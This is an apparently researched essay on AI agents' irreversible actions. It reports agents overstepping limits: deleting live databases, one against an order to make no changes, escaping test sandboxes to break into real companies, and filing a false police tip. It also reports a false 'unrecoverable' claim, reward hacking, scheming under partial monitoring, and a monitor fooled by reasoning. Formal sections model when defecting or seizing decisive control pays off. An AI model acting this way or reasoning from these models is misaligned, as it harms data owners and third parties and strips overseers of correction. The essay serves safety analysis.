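Liability may change how a company supervises its next agent, but it doesn't restore a deleted database. In the incidents reported so far, recovery depended mostly on whether a copy had survived and whether anyone noticed the damage in time.

### How often agents do something irreversible

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. Claude read each call in context, including the instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether the action appeared irreversible. The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so many of these calls were probably actions someone wanted.

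All the data came from one provider, between late 2025 and early 2026. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, where files often have a version history. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read the conversations, but they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. They also couldn't separate real work from tests, and they suspect that several of the riskiest groups of calls were security exercises.

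Judging calls one at a time hides how they add up over a long task. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of $n$ calls included at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^n$$

which is 55% for a task of 100 calls. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of such tasks is likely to be lower than 55%, but it could still be far above 0.8%.

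Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and 73% as having some human involvement. These are probably overestimates, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People were less involved in the hardest tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%).

New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions to watching for problems. Watching can work when a long job slowly goes wrong, but it is little use when a deletion takes seconds.

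### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, on April 24, 2026, PocketOS's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a staging environment, a test version of the live system. In about nine seconds, it deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database at the cloud host Railway, along with the backups stored with the volume.

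According to Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), an agent that had not been told to delete a database decided that doing so was a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. It found a Railway token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its website, but the agent sent the command directly to Railway's API, which carried it out immediately.

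PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a 30-hour timeline of the disruption. He wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026) that some of his customers could not run their businesses without the software. He seems to have written this before he got the data back, so 30 hours is not the recovery time. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the database or the backups, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In the meantime, PocketOS staff rebuilt records from payment receipts and email logs, Particle News reports.

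On April 27, about three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data center fails, even for customers who have set up no backups of their own, and the agent's command had not touched these. Crane had said the ordinary backups were deleted, whereas Abdelwahab writes that the command made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Either way, PocketOS could not have recovered the data on its own, because only Railway could access the surviving copy.

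Railway has since changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours there too, and it now delays deleting the backups. With these delays, PocketOS could itself have undone the deletion within minutes. But 48 hours is short for a business that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday, the time to undo it runs out at 17:00 on Sunday, before staff return on Monday morning.

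### Two Railway customers without a rescue

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a volume through the same API command and asked Railway for any copy it might have. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the dashboard. It is unclear whether an agent or a person sent the command.

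Railway later reversed the same command for PocketOS, so "permanently" may have meant that the company didn't offer customers a way to recover the data, even if it still had a copy in storage. Or there may have been no disaster copy of this particular volume. Crane's post had drawn a lot of attention by the time Railway found his data, which probably helped him.

A command inside the database of a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada deleted its tables, including bookings, customer details and financial records. The forum user docrocket-mad asked for help 20 minutes later in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (2026). The mistake may have been a person's rather than an agent's. The dashboard showed no backups, so the owner cited PocketOS and asked Railway to check its disaster copies.

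The reply marked as the solution turned this down. It said that PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway's own systems handle and guard against, whereas here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Railway could not roll back individual commands in a customer's database, and the reply added that this had nothing to do with willingness to help. Any disaster copy Railway had from before the accident would presumably have contained the tables, so the refusal is a little hard to reconcile with the PocketOS rescue. When the thread closed, the owner had saved the raw database files and was trying to reconstruct the tables from the log of changes.

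This owner noticed the damage soon enough to save the log, but had no backup. Delayed deletion wouldn't have helped, because nobody had deleted the volume. Point-in-time recovery would have helped, and Railway's documentation now describes it for MySQL databases, with an archive that goes back seven days. If part of the archive is missing, the restored database won't start, so the customer doesn't unknowingly get one with missing rows.

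Some customers decided not to rely on the host's promises alone. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (2026), sungkhum asked what Railway would change after PocketOS, and another customer replied that they had already added a second backup to their own project.

### Other deletions compared

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit and had told it to make no more changes. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him the database could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterward that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation.

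The agent's false report could have done more damage than the deletion. An owner who believes the data is gone may stop looking for a way to restore it and miss the recovery window, or start entering new records that a later restore would erase. People at PocketOS's host also said at first that its data was unrecoverable, so it seems worth trying every recovery option before accepting such an answer.

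In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to clean up duplicate cloud resources. It ran a command that destroyed the live system, including the database and its automatic snapshots. Grigorev could see no remaining copy, but Amazon's support staff found a snapshot on their side and restored it.

A smaller accident in July 2025 ended worse. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files from his programming experiments into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder and didn't check whether it existed. Instead of moving the files, it then gave each one the name intended for the folder, so each file overwrote the one before it.

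| Case | What the agent did | What recovered the data | Time taken | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database after an order to change nothing | Replit's rollback | Apparently about a day or less | Apparently nothing |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Overwrote files while trying to move them | Nothing | No recovery | All but the last file moved |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Destroyed a live system with its database and snapshots | A snapshot that only Amazon could see | About a day | Apparently nothing |
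| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database and the backups stored with it | Railway's offsite disaster copy | About three days | Apparently nothing |

The last column covers only data. Recovering the data did not undo the disruption to a car rental company that could not look up its reservations on a Saturday morning, or restore the time someone at PocketOS spent rebuilding by hand bookings that were later found intact.

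In two of the four cases, the owner's data was recovered from a copy the owner could not see. It is encouraging that large cloud hosts keep spare copies for their own reasons, but these copies are a poor basis for planning because the customer doesn't know how old they are or whether the host will look for them. Gupta's files were on his own computer, where no host was keeping a spare copy.

### Intrusions into other people's systems

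Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane were all trying to recover their own data, and they knew an agent had deleted it. People outside the company that runs an agent may not know that it has touched their systems.

The best-documented cases come from security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude was supposed to break into fictional companies inside a sealed environment. A configuration error left the environment connected to the internet, and Claude got into the systems of three real organizations and harmed them. The models were running without the safeguards that normally block such behavior in released products, so these incidents don't show how often ordinary deployments go wrong.

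In one case, Claude obtained passwords and other credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's September 9 report, Claude also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, which Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One of those systems leaked credentials, and Claude used them to enter the database of the company that owned the system. In the third, Claude broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

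The public registry that hosted the package removed it within about an hour. Containment was quick because the registry's own security systems acted without waiting for anyone at Anthropic. The removal prevented further installations, but Claude already had the security company's credentials.

The organizations learned of the intrusions much later. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, had found all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic began the review because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without that disclosure, the three organizations might have learned of the intrusions even later.

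The review covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth intrusion, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. The automated search had overlooked the set of records that included this run. Anthropic found the intrusion in August, while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and has since notified everyone affected. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out and found no further cases of similar severity.

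Many backups don't last seven months. A company that learns in August about a January intrusion may also have deleted the relevant logs, which would make it hard to establish what the intruder changed.

Better monitoring could shorten these delays. In Anthropic's tests, its new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behavior. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the package incident, because Claude's reasoning kept describing the environment as a simulation and the monitor treated that description as true.

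Similar harm occurred when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, again with the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

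### A false tip to the police

The sensitive form mentioned at the start was a police tip form. On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page gave no description of a suspect.

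Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

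Anthropic's notification did not prevent any harm, because the spam label had already kept the tip from detectives. If they had received the tip, they might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or told the victim's family about a new lead. A correction in October would have ended the search, but it would not have recovered the detectives' time or undone the effect on the family.

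The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies, and the company says it notified each agency. In one case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. To limit harm from future tests, Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

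### Why some damage surfaced in minutes and some in months

Damage that interrupts someone's work tends to get noticed while copies and logs still exist. PocketOS could tell that its database was gone without a monitoring system because its product stopped working, and the science education business was asking for help within 20 minutes. Damage is harder to notice when an agent copies a password, which interrupts nothing, or sends police a false tip, which looks much like any other tip.

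This suggests that backups work better against deletion than against subtle changes or copying. If an agent deletes a whole price list, the shop will probably restore it the same day. If it changes one price in 50, the shop may take weeks to notice, and by then the last correct backup may be gone or the correct prices may be mixed with later edits. If it sends the list to a competitor, a backup won't help, however early the shop finds out.

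The companies in the Akeyless survey estimated that they would take 14 hours on average to detect a compromised agent. The 81 days and seven months in Anthropic's cases are not directly comparable, because they come from a few bad examples in one developer's tests. But Anthropic had full records of what its models did, and staff who study those models. A small firm that runs a purchased agent may have neither, and might never find out that its agent sent a stranger a false message.

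Outsiders also depend on the agent's operator to tell them what happened. The operator has reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment and possible lawsuits, and may not know whom to contact. Six days after finding the three intrusions, Anthropic had reached two of the organizations and was still trying to contact the third.

### The cases nobody reports

These incidents can't be used to estimate what share of agents' damage people repair. A programmer who reverts an agent's bad edit in ten seconds has no reason to write about it, so the public record leaves out most of the easiest recoveries, which makes recovery look worse than it is. But a company that loses its data for good may prefer not to tell its customers, and nobody can report damage they haven't noticed. Both of these gaps make recovery look better than it is, and there is no good way to tell whether they outweigh the missing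 easy recoveries.

Publicity can also affect recovery. Crane's post embarrassed both a cloud host and the company behind a well-known AI product, which gave several companies a reason to help him recover his database. Someone who lost family recipes to the same agent would probably get a standard reply from customer support.

The deletions all look like mistakes. Replit's agent was wrong about its own rollback feature, and Gemini CLI did not check whether a folder existed. Claude Code destroyed Grigorev's live system while cleaning up duplicates. Abdelwahab suggests that agents often don't understand the difference between a test system and a live one, which would fit what happened at PocketOS. The police tip seems to have resulted from a careless task and a gap in the instructions.

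The intrusions are harder to classify. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and seemed to believe the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had revised this view and attributed them partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which Claude explained away evidence that the systems were real, though it still did not find that Claude had any goal beyond the exercise.

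None of these agents is known to have looked for the surviving backups to destroy them. The offsite copy that PocketOS recovered from survived a single misguided command, but the incident did not test whether it would survive an agent trying to keep the data deleted.

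## How does the prospect of being undone change what an agent gains by defecting?

The agents in the reported deletions had nothing to gain from the data they destroyed, so a backup could not have deterred them. An agent that defects wants something, and if it can plan, it can also judge beforehand whether people will let it keep what it takes.

### The best rogue option against the best permitted one

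In a 2025 essay, the second in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces this choice to a comparison between an AI system's best rogue option and its best non-rogue one. "Rogue" here means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, which is narrower than defection. But his earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* applies the same comparison to milder acts, such as interfering with a shutdown.

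Carlsmith describes an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. In his framework, her decision depends on five things: how satisfied she is with staying honest, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it (her "inhibition"), how likely she is to succeed, and how much she minds the consequences of failing. Because of inhibition, someone might refuse to steal a bank's money even if they want it and expect to get away with taking it.

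Backups, short-lived tokens and reversible payments change what an agent can achieve. Carlsmith calls this option control, whereas training an agent to dislike theft is motivation control. He thinks the debate about AI alignment has focused on extreme versions of both, such as a system that people could trust with unlimited power. Societies usually combine the two kinds of control to prevent crime, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

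The comparison between defecting and complying applies only to an agent that makes plans, sticks to them, considers going rogue, and cares about results far enough ahead. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to profit from hacking into extra computers. A short horizon can also weaken deterrence, because an agent that cares only about the next ten minutes has no reason to avoid a rollback tomorrow.

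### A formula for recovery and deterrence

Economists have made similar calculations about human offenders since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. If the offense brings an income $Y$, and conviction has probability $p$ and costs the offender $f$, the expected value of the offense is

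$$p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

where $U$ measures how much the person values an outcome. For someone indifferent to risk, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a 50% chance of a $200 fine. Real people seem to respond more to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the punishment, according to research cited by Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*.

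Becker's $f$ can include both the loss of the proceeds and any further punishment. With AI agents it helps to separate them, because taking back a gain and punishing an agent work differently.

Suppose an agent wants to run as many experiments as possible. It can ask for computing time and get 4 machine-days, or take 10 machine-days reserved for another team. The permitted option is worth $B = 4$ and the gain from defecting is $G = 10$. Let $d$ be the chance that staff discover the theft in time, $r$ the share of the gain they then take back, and $L$ an added penalty, such as a cut in the agent's later allowance. Defection is worth

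$$(1-d)\,G + d\,[(1-r)\,G - L] = G(1-dr) - dL$$

and pays only if this exceeds $B$. The table shows its value for a penalty of 5 machine-days.

| | Discovery likely ($d = 0.8$) | Discovery unlikely ($d = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff take nothing back ($r = 0$) | 6 | 8.5 |
| Staff take back 90% ($r = 0.9$) | −1.2 | 5.8 |

Defection beats the permitted 4 in three of the four cases. It fails only if staff are likely to notice and can also cancel the agent's jobs before it has used most of the stolen time. Rearranging the formula gives the detection rate needed to deter the agent:

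$$d > \frac{G-B}{rG+L}$$

With 90% recovery, the detection probability needed to deter defection is 6/14, or about 43%. With no recovery it is 6/5, or 120%, so even certain detection would not be enough.

A larger penalty could make up for the lack of recovery. At $d = 0.8$ and $r = 0$, a penalty of 8 would reduce the value of defection to 3.6. But a penalty works only if the agent minds it, and the threat of shutdown does not deter an agent that does not care whether it keeps running. Taking back the gain works as long as the agent wanted what it took, so it is probably the more dependable deterrent.

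Recovery without a penalty ($L = 0$) can never make defection worth less than zero, so an agent with nothing to gain from the permitted option might as well defect. In the example, where the permitted option brings 4 machine-days, recovery of 90% without a penalty would deter the agent only if staff caught more than two thirds of thefts.

The formula treats late discovery as no discovery. If staff have a 30% chance of noticing early enough to take back the computing time, but an 80% chance of noticing eventually and imposing the penalty, defection is worth $10 \times 0.73 - 0.8 \times 5 = 3.3$, and the agent is better off asking. This assumes that the company is still using the agent when it finds out, and that the agent expected this.

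Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimates of $d$ and $r$. Even PocketOS could not see the offsite copy that saved its database, so the copy could hardly have deterred an agent from deleting the database. Telling agents about such a copy might deter them, but a determined agent would then know to destroy the copy first.

The formula also omits inhibition, which here is the agent's dislike of taking other teams' resources. If that dislike offsets 3 machine-days of gain, the 6 in the table falls to 3, and the agent asks for permission even though nobody could take the time back.

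### Undoing the harm without undoing the gain

In the formula, $r$ measures what the agent loses, which may differ from what its victims get back. Suppose the jobs the agent runs on stolen machine time also overwrite the other team's files. Restoring the files from a backup repairs that harm completely, but if the experiments have finished, the agent keeps the results and $r$ is zero. Conversely, staff might take back nine of the ten machine-days, but too late for the other team to meet a deadline.

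*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that companies describe an undo by its consequences instead of by the command it reverses. To judge whether the prospect of an undo would deter an agent from defecting, companies also need to know whether the agent would still have what it wanted afterward.

| What the agent does | What recovery can do about the harm | What then happens to the gain |
|---|---|---|
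| Moves money to an account it controls | Return the money, if the bank acts in time | The agent loses it |
| Copies a secret file and deletes the original | Restore the original | The agent keeps its copy |
| Rewrites a test so that bad code gets a high score | Restore the test | The score stands unless someone withdraws it |
| Deletes test results that would lead to its replacement | Restore the results | The agent loses it |
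| Deletes a database it has no use for | Restore the database | There was none |

A score is especially hard to take back during training, when software grades a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Restoring the test afterward does not reverse the adjustment. The developer would have to return to an earlier version of the model and lose whatever else it had learned since.

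If an agent would gain nothing from destroying a database, it has no reason to do so on purpose, and a backup protects only against mistakes and outside attackers. But destroying data can help an agent keep what it gained from another act. An agent that steals computing time and then deletes the logs has lowered $d$. A copy of the logs that the agent can't reach raises $d$ again, and so could deter the theft without undoing any of it.

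### Would people carry out the threat?

The formula assumes that people respond whenever they discover a theft in time. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks when they would. In his model, a superintelligent system places no value on human welfare and needs zinc, which people own. The system moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can either do nothing or retake the zinc and punish the system, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power.

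The table gives Thompson's payoffs, with invented numbers in brackets.

| What happens | System's payoff | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The system trades | $E_a$ (4) | $E_h$ (6) |
| It steals and people do nothing | $S_a$ (10) | $-H_h$ (−8) |
| It steals and people retake the zinc and punish it | $-P_a$ (−5) | $-C_h$ (−3) |

We can solve the game by starting with the last move. Once the system has stolen the zinc, people lose 8 by doing nothing and 3 by responding, so they respond. The system can foresee this, so it trades and gets 4 rather than stealing and getting −5. If people would instead lose 12 by responding, they would accept the loss of 8, and the system would foresee that and steal. The threat to respond is credible only if people lose less by responding than by tolerating the theft, or $C_h < H_h$.

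The punished theft is the case $d = 1$ and $r = 1$ in the earlier formula, which then reduces to $-L$. Thompson's game leaves out undetected thefts and adds the losses that come from responding. When those losses are small, recovery therefore helps deterrence both by taking the gain away from the agent and by making people more willing to act. A shop whose agent shares an API key with the checkout page might tolerate a small theft because canceling the key would stop sales. Giving the agent its own key would make the shop's threat to cancel it more believable.

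Thompson concludes that the best amount of harm from AI may be above zero, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. Tolerating some harm could encourage an agent to commit many thefts, each too small to justify a response. But a single round of the game leaves out some of a company's reasons to respond. A firm that runs the same agent every day might spend $50 undoing a $5 theft to discourage the next one. It could also set up an automatic response in advance, so that nobody has to decide after each theft whether responding is worthwhile.

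### Thompson's cases without sanctions

Thompson then considers a system too powerful for people to punish, and describes three reasons it might still hold back.

People may be able to move to the territory of a rival system. If the local system takes everything, people leave with much of their capacity to produce, so it may prefer to "skim" a smaller amount. If people can't leave, a system that takes everything still destroys their reason to produce more, so it may prefer to "tax" them. The same condition covers both cases. Let $S_a$ be the gain from taking everything once, $T_a$ what skimming or taxing brings in each period, and $s_a$ what the system gets in each later period after taking everything. The system holds back if

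$$\delta \ge \frac{S_a-T_a}{S_a-s_a}$$

where $\delta$ is the value it places on a unit of zinc next period compared with one now. If $S_a = 10$, $T_a = 6$ and $s_a = 2$, the threshold is 0.5. A system that values next year's zinc at 90% of this year's would tax, and one that values it at 30% would take everything.

In the third case, the system has only one chance to take anything. People respond by making just enough zinc for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing. The system can ignore them or pay them now for zinc they will produce later. If ignoring them is worth 3 and trading is worth 4, the system pays as long as it values later delivery at least three quarters as much as immediate delivery.

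Thompson argues that the worst outcome happens only if people have no credible sanctions and no way to leave, and the system is impatient. He also thinks that giving AI systems short-term preferences could backfire, because in his model a short-sighted system has less reason to leave people with anything. Other researchers have proposed such preferences to make systems less likely to seek power or resist being shut down.

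All three cases require the system to keep having a use for what people produce. Thompson argues that even a system better than people at making zinc might have more valuable uses for its time. That may be so, but people also occupy land and use electricity. If taking everything let the system earn 7 in each later period by using those resources itself, the threshold in the example would rise to $4/3$, and no amount of patience would restrain it. Even if Thompson's argument holds, people in these cases have already lost the power to correct the system and depend on remaining useful to it.

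### Do real agents respond to these incentives?

No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have varied only whether people would take back what an agent gained by defecting. The available experiments vary related factors, such as the penalty, the monitoring or the usefulness of cheating.

The closest evidence on this question comes from an experiment on reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. In a later experiment with 168 agents per condition, 96% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. This fell to 68% when one added line reported that an audit had reversed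 the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalized.

That is a large effect for one sentence, but the sentence mentioned both a reversal and a penalty, and Vaid did not test them separately. It also described what had happened to a teammate. The agents may have concluded that cheating was not allowed, without estimating the chance that the same would happen to them. Vaid favors a similar explanation, that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission. In another of his experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a teammate's cheat still cheated. Some agents seem to copy a method that works even when they can see from the record that it brought no reward.

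Penalties had less effect in the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built. Agents based on the model Grok could punch, steal and set fire to buildings, and other agents could report them. A signed record of every action raised the share of reports that led to proof from 42% to 92%, and crime was lower in four of five paired comparisons. But sanctioned agents carried on as before, committing their next crime after a median of one simulated hour. One agent, whose prompt steered it toward crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this result mostly reflects that agent's behavior. Software that refused criminal actions blocked all 341 attempts in 18 runs. Two of the three researchers had designed the record system they were testing, though the team registered its plans in advance and reported every run.

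*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had open models play thousands of simulated people who could choose to commit a crime. With one of the models, fewer characters chose crime as the expected punishment rose from nothing to extremely severe. This shows that the model can imitate deterrence in people, but an agent acting on its own account may behave differently.

Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of detection deters agents from cheating. In *Truthgate* (2026), four different one-sentence notices meant to deter cheating each reduced it by 64% to 95% in one Claude model on impossible coding tasks, without measurably reducing honest successes. The remaining cheating did not move to a channel that the researchers described as unrecorded, as it might have if the model had been estimating its chances of being caught. In *CheatBench* (2026), agents that said they suspected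 their honesty was being tested cheated no less than others.

Monitoring can even increase scheming. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five agents in scenarios where they could secretly pursue a goal that conflicted with their task. In several commercial models, monitoring the agents' actions but not their reasoning increased this behavior. Ruan and colleagues suggest that agents may treat partial monitoring as an obstacle to plan around. They chose only scenarios where at least one model misbehaved, so their results are a better guide to the effect of monitoring than to how often agents scheme.

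There is somewhat better evidence that agents respond to $G$, the gain. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that agents rarely broke rules to achieve a task, but did so more often when breaking them was more useful. Raising the stakes of the task had less effect. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) varied 12 features of the environment, six of them relevant to an agent's strategy, across 23 models and 11 settings. The strategic and non-strategic features explained unsanctioned behavior about equally well, and the strategic ones did not have more influence in more capable models.

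Current agents therefore seem to respond to what looks useful or permitted, and there is less evidence that they weigh the chance of losing what they gain. To test this directly, researchers could tell four groups of agents different things about detection and recovery, with one group for each cell of the earlier table. An agent that calculated as the formula assumes would behave well only in the group told that discovery is likely and recovery is 90%. An agent that took any mention of an audit as a sign of disapproval would behave better in all four groups than it would if no audit were mentioned.

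### Can an undo option make agents or users careless?

An undo option might also encourage mistakes. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ambiguous requests, such as canceling a person's flight reservation when the search displays one reservation but reports two matches. In most experiments, the agent could not undo the action. The study also tested 13 older agents in a version where the tool's description labeled the action reversible and the agent had a second tool to restore the record.

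Agents that had held back when the action was irreversible acted more often when it could be undone. When the request named one clear record and then an ambiguous one, four of the agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. Of the 12 agents that acted when the search reported a second match, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. Zhao and colleagues did not test the newest Claude and GPT models on the reversible version. In the irreversible version, those models always looked up the second reservation and never canceled either one without asking.

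Acting on a guess can be reasonable if the action is easy to undo. Suppose the agent has an even chance of canceling the wrong reservation, and that asking first or restoring a canceled reservation would each take the user one minute. If the agent cancels one and immediately mentions the other, the user loses half a minute on average. If it says nothing, and a wrong cancellation means the traveler loses three hours at the airport, the average loss is 90 minutes. The agents in the experiment often acted as if someone would use the undo tool, but didn't tell the user anything that would prompt it.

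The same temptation affects developers. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) calls it moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences or a safeguard removes them. If software reliably cancels failed bookings, a developer may let the agent guess more often rather than bother users with questions. The paper proposes lowering the agent's reputation score after every rollback, even one that leaves no damage. In the formula, this adds a penalty $L$ to full recovery.

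Such a penalty could discourage agents from admitting mistakes. In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to return to an earlier checkpoint. If each rewind lowered its score, an agent that cared about the score would have a reason to leave the error in place and hope nobody noticed. A smaller penalty for errors the agent reports would reduce this problem.

Users may also watch an agent less closely when they have backups. In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times. Nobody seems to have measured whether backups have the same effect. If they do, backups could lose much of their deterrent value. In the computing example, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.9 while $d$ falls from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the value of defection only from 6 to 5.8.

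## Why is an irreversible opportunity different in kind?

Agents email customers every day, and nobody can unsend those emails. Since irreversible actions are so common, it isn't obvious why an irreversible opportunity to defect should be special.

Sunstein (2008) takes the objection further in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, arguing that every loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, for example, never gets the afternoon back. He also suggests that reversible and irreversible harms may lie on a continuum, since people can restore even a lost forest if they pay enough.

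All of this is true of outcomes, but an agent that plans to defect also has to consider how people will respond. They can usually do a great deal even when the damage is permanent.

### Permanent damage and lost control

If an agent wipes a company's only archive, the company can still correct the agent, so the agent still risks discovery and punishment. If the agent instead locks every administrator out of the company's systems and copies itself to rented servers, the company can no longer stop it, but the cloud host can switch off the servers and the police can seize them. Corrective power exists at several levels, just as Railway still had a copy of the PocketOS database when PocketOS had none. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people may recover from losing control to AI only if systems at every relevant level can absorb failures, reset and rebuild. An opportunity is decisive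 only if success would permanently remove corrective power at all these levels.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the fact that a loss has not been recovered by some date does not prove that it never will be. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent should explain why realistic routes to recovery would stay closed.

Official definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether people must be unable to recover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition applies only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". The Replit deletion arguably meets the first definition but not the second, because regaining control was easy. A decisive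 opportunity is a stricter standard than either, because it requires that there be no path back at all, even an unclear one.

### The same gain with no response

Consider again the agent that can get 4 machine-days by asking or take 10 from another team, with a penalty worth 5. It has to get past people twice. The theft must first work, and staff may then discover it and cancel the jobs. Let $s$ be the chance that the theft works, and assume that a failed attempt always brings the penalty. With an 80% chance of discovery and 90% recovery, a completed theft is worth −1.2, as the earlier formula showed, so an attempt is worth

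$$-1.2s - 5(1-s)$$

This is negative for every $s$. Now suppose that success also ends people's ability to respond. The attempt is then worth

$$10s - 5(1-s) = 15s - 5$$

which exceeds the permitted 4 once $s$ passes 0.6.

| Chance that the attempt works | Value if people can still respond | Value if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| 60% | −2.7 | 4.0 |
| 90% | −1.6 | 8.5 |
| 100% | −1.2 | 10.0 |

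The gain is 10 machine-days in both columns. The theft was unattractive because it could be discovered, reversed and punished, and success now prevents all three. A real decisive opportunity would probably offer much more than 10 machine-days, because a system that nobody can stop could also take next week's. In Thompson's game, too, the threat that restrained the system was a move people made after the theft, which they could not make here.

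A larger penalty helps only while failure is reasonably likely. With a permitted option of 4 and a gain of 10, a penalty $L$ deters the agent as long as

$$s < \frac{4+L}{10+L}$$

A penalty of 20 raises the chance of success an agent needs before the attempt is worthwhile from 60% to 80%. If the attempt has a 95% chance of working, the penalty must exceed 110 to deter the agent, and at 99% it must exceed 590. Developers can't threaten an agent with more than it has to lose, so at some point no penalty they can impose is large enough.

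Beforehand, people can still make success less likely or the permitted option better. If the agent's inhibition against taking over is strong enough to offset more than 6 machine-days, the agent will also ask for permission even when success is certain.

### A thousand opportunities

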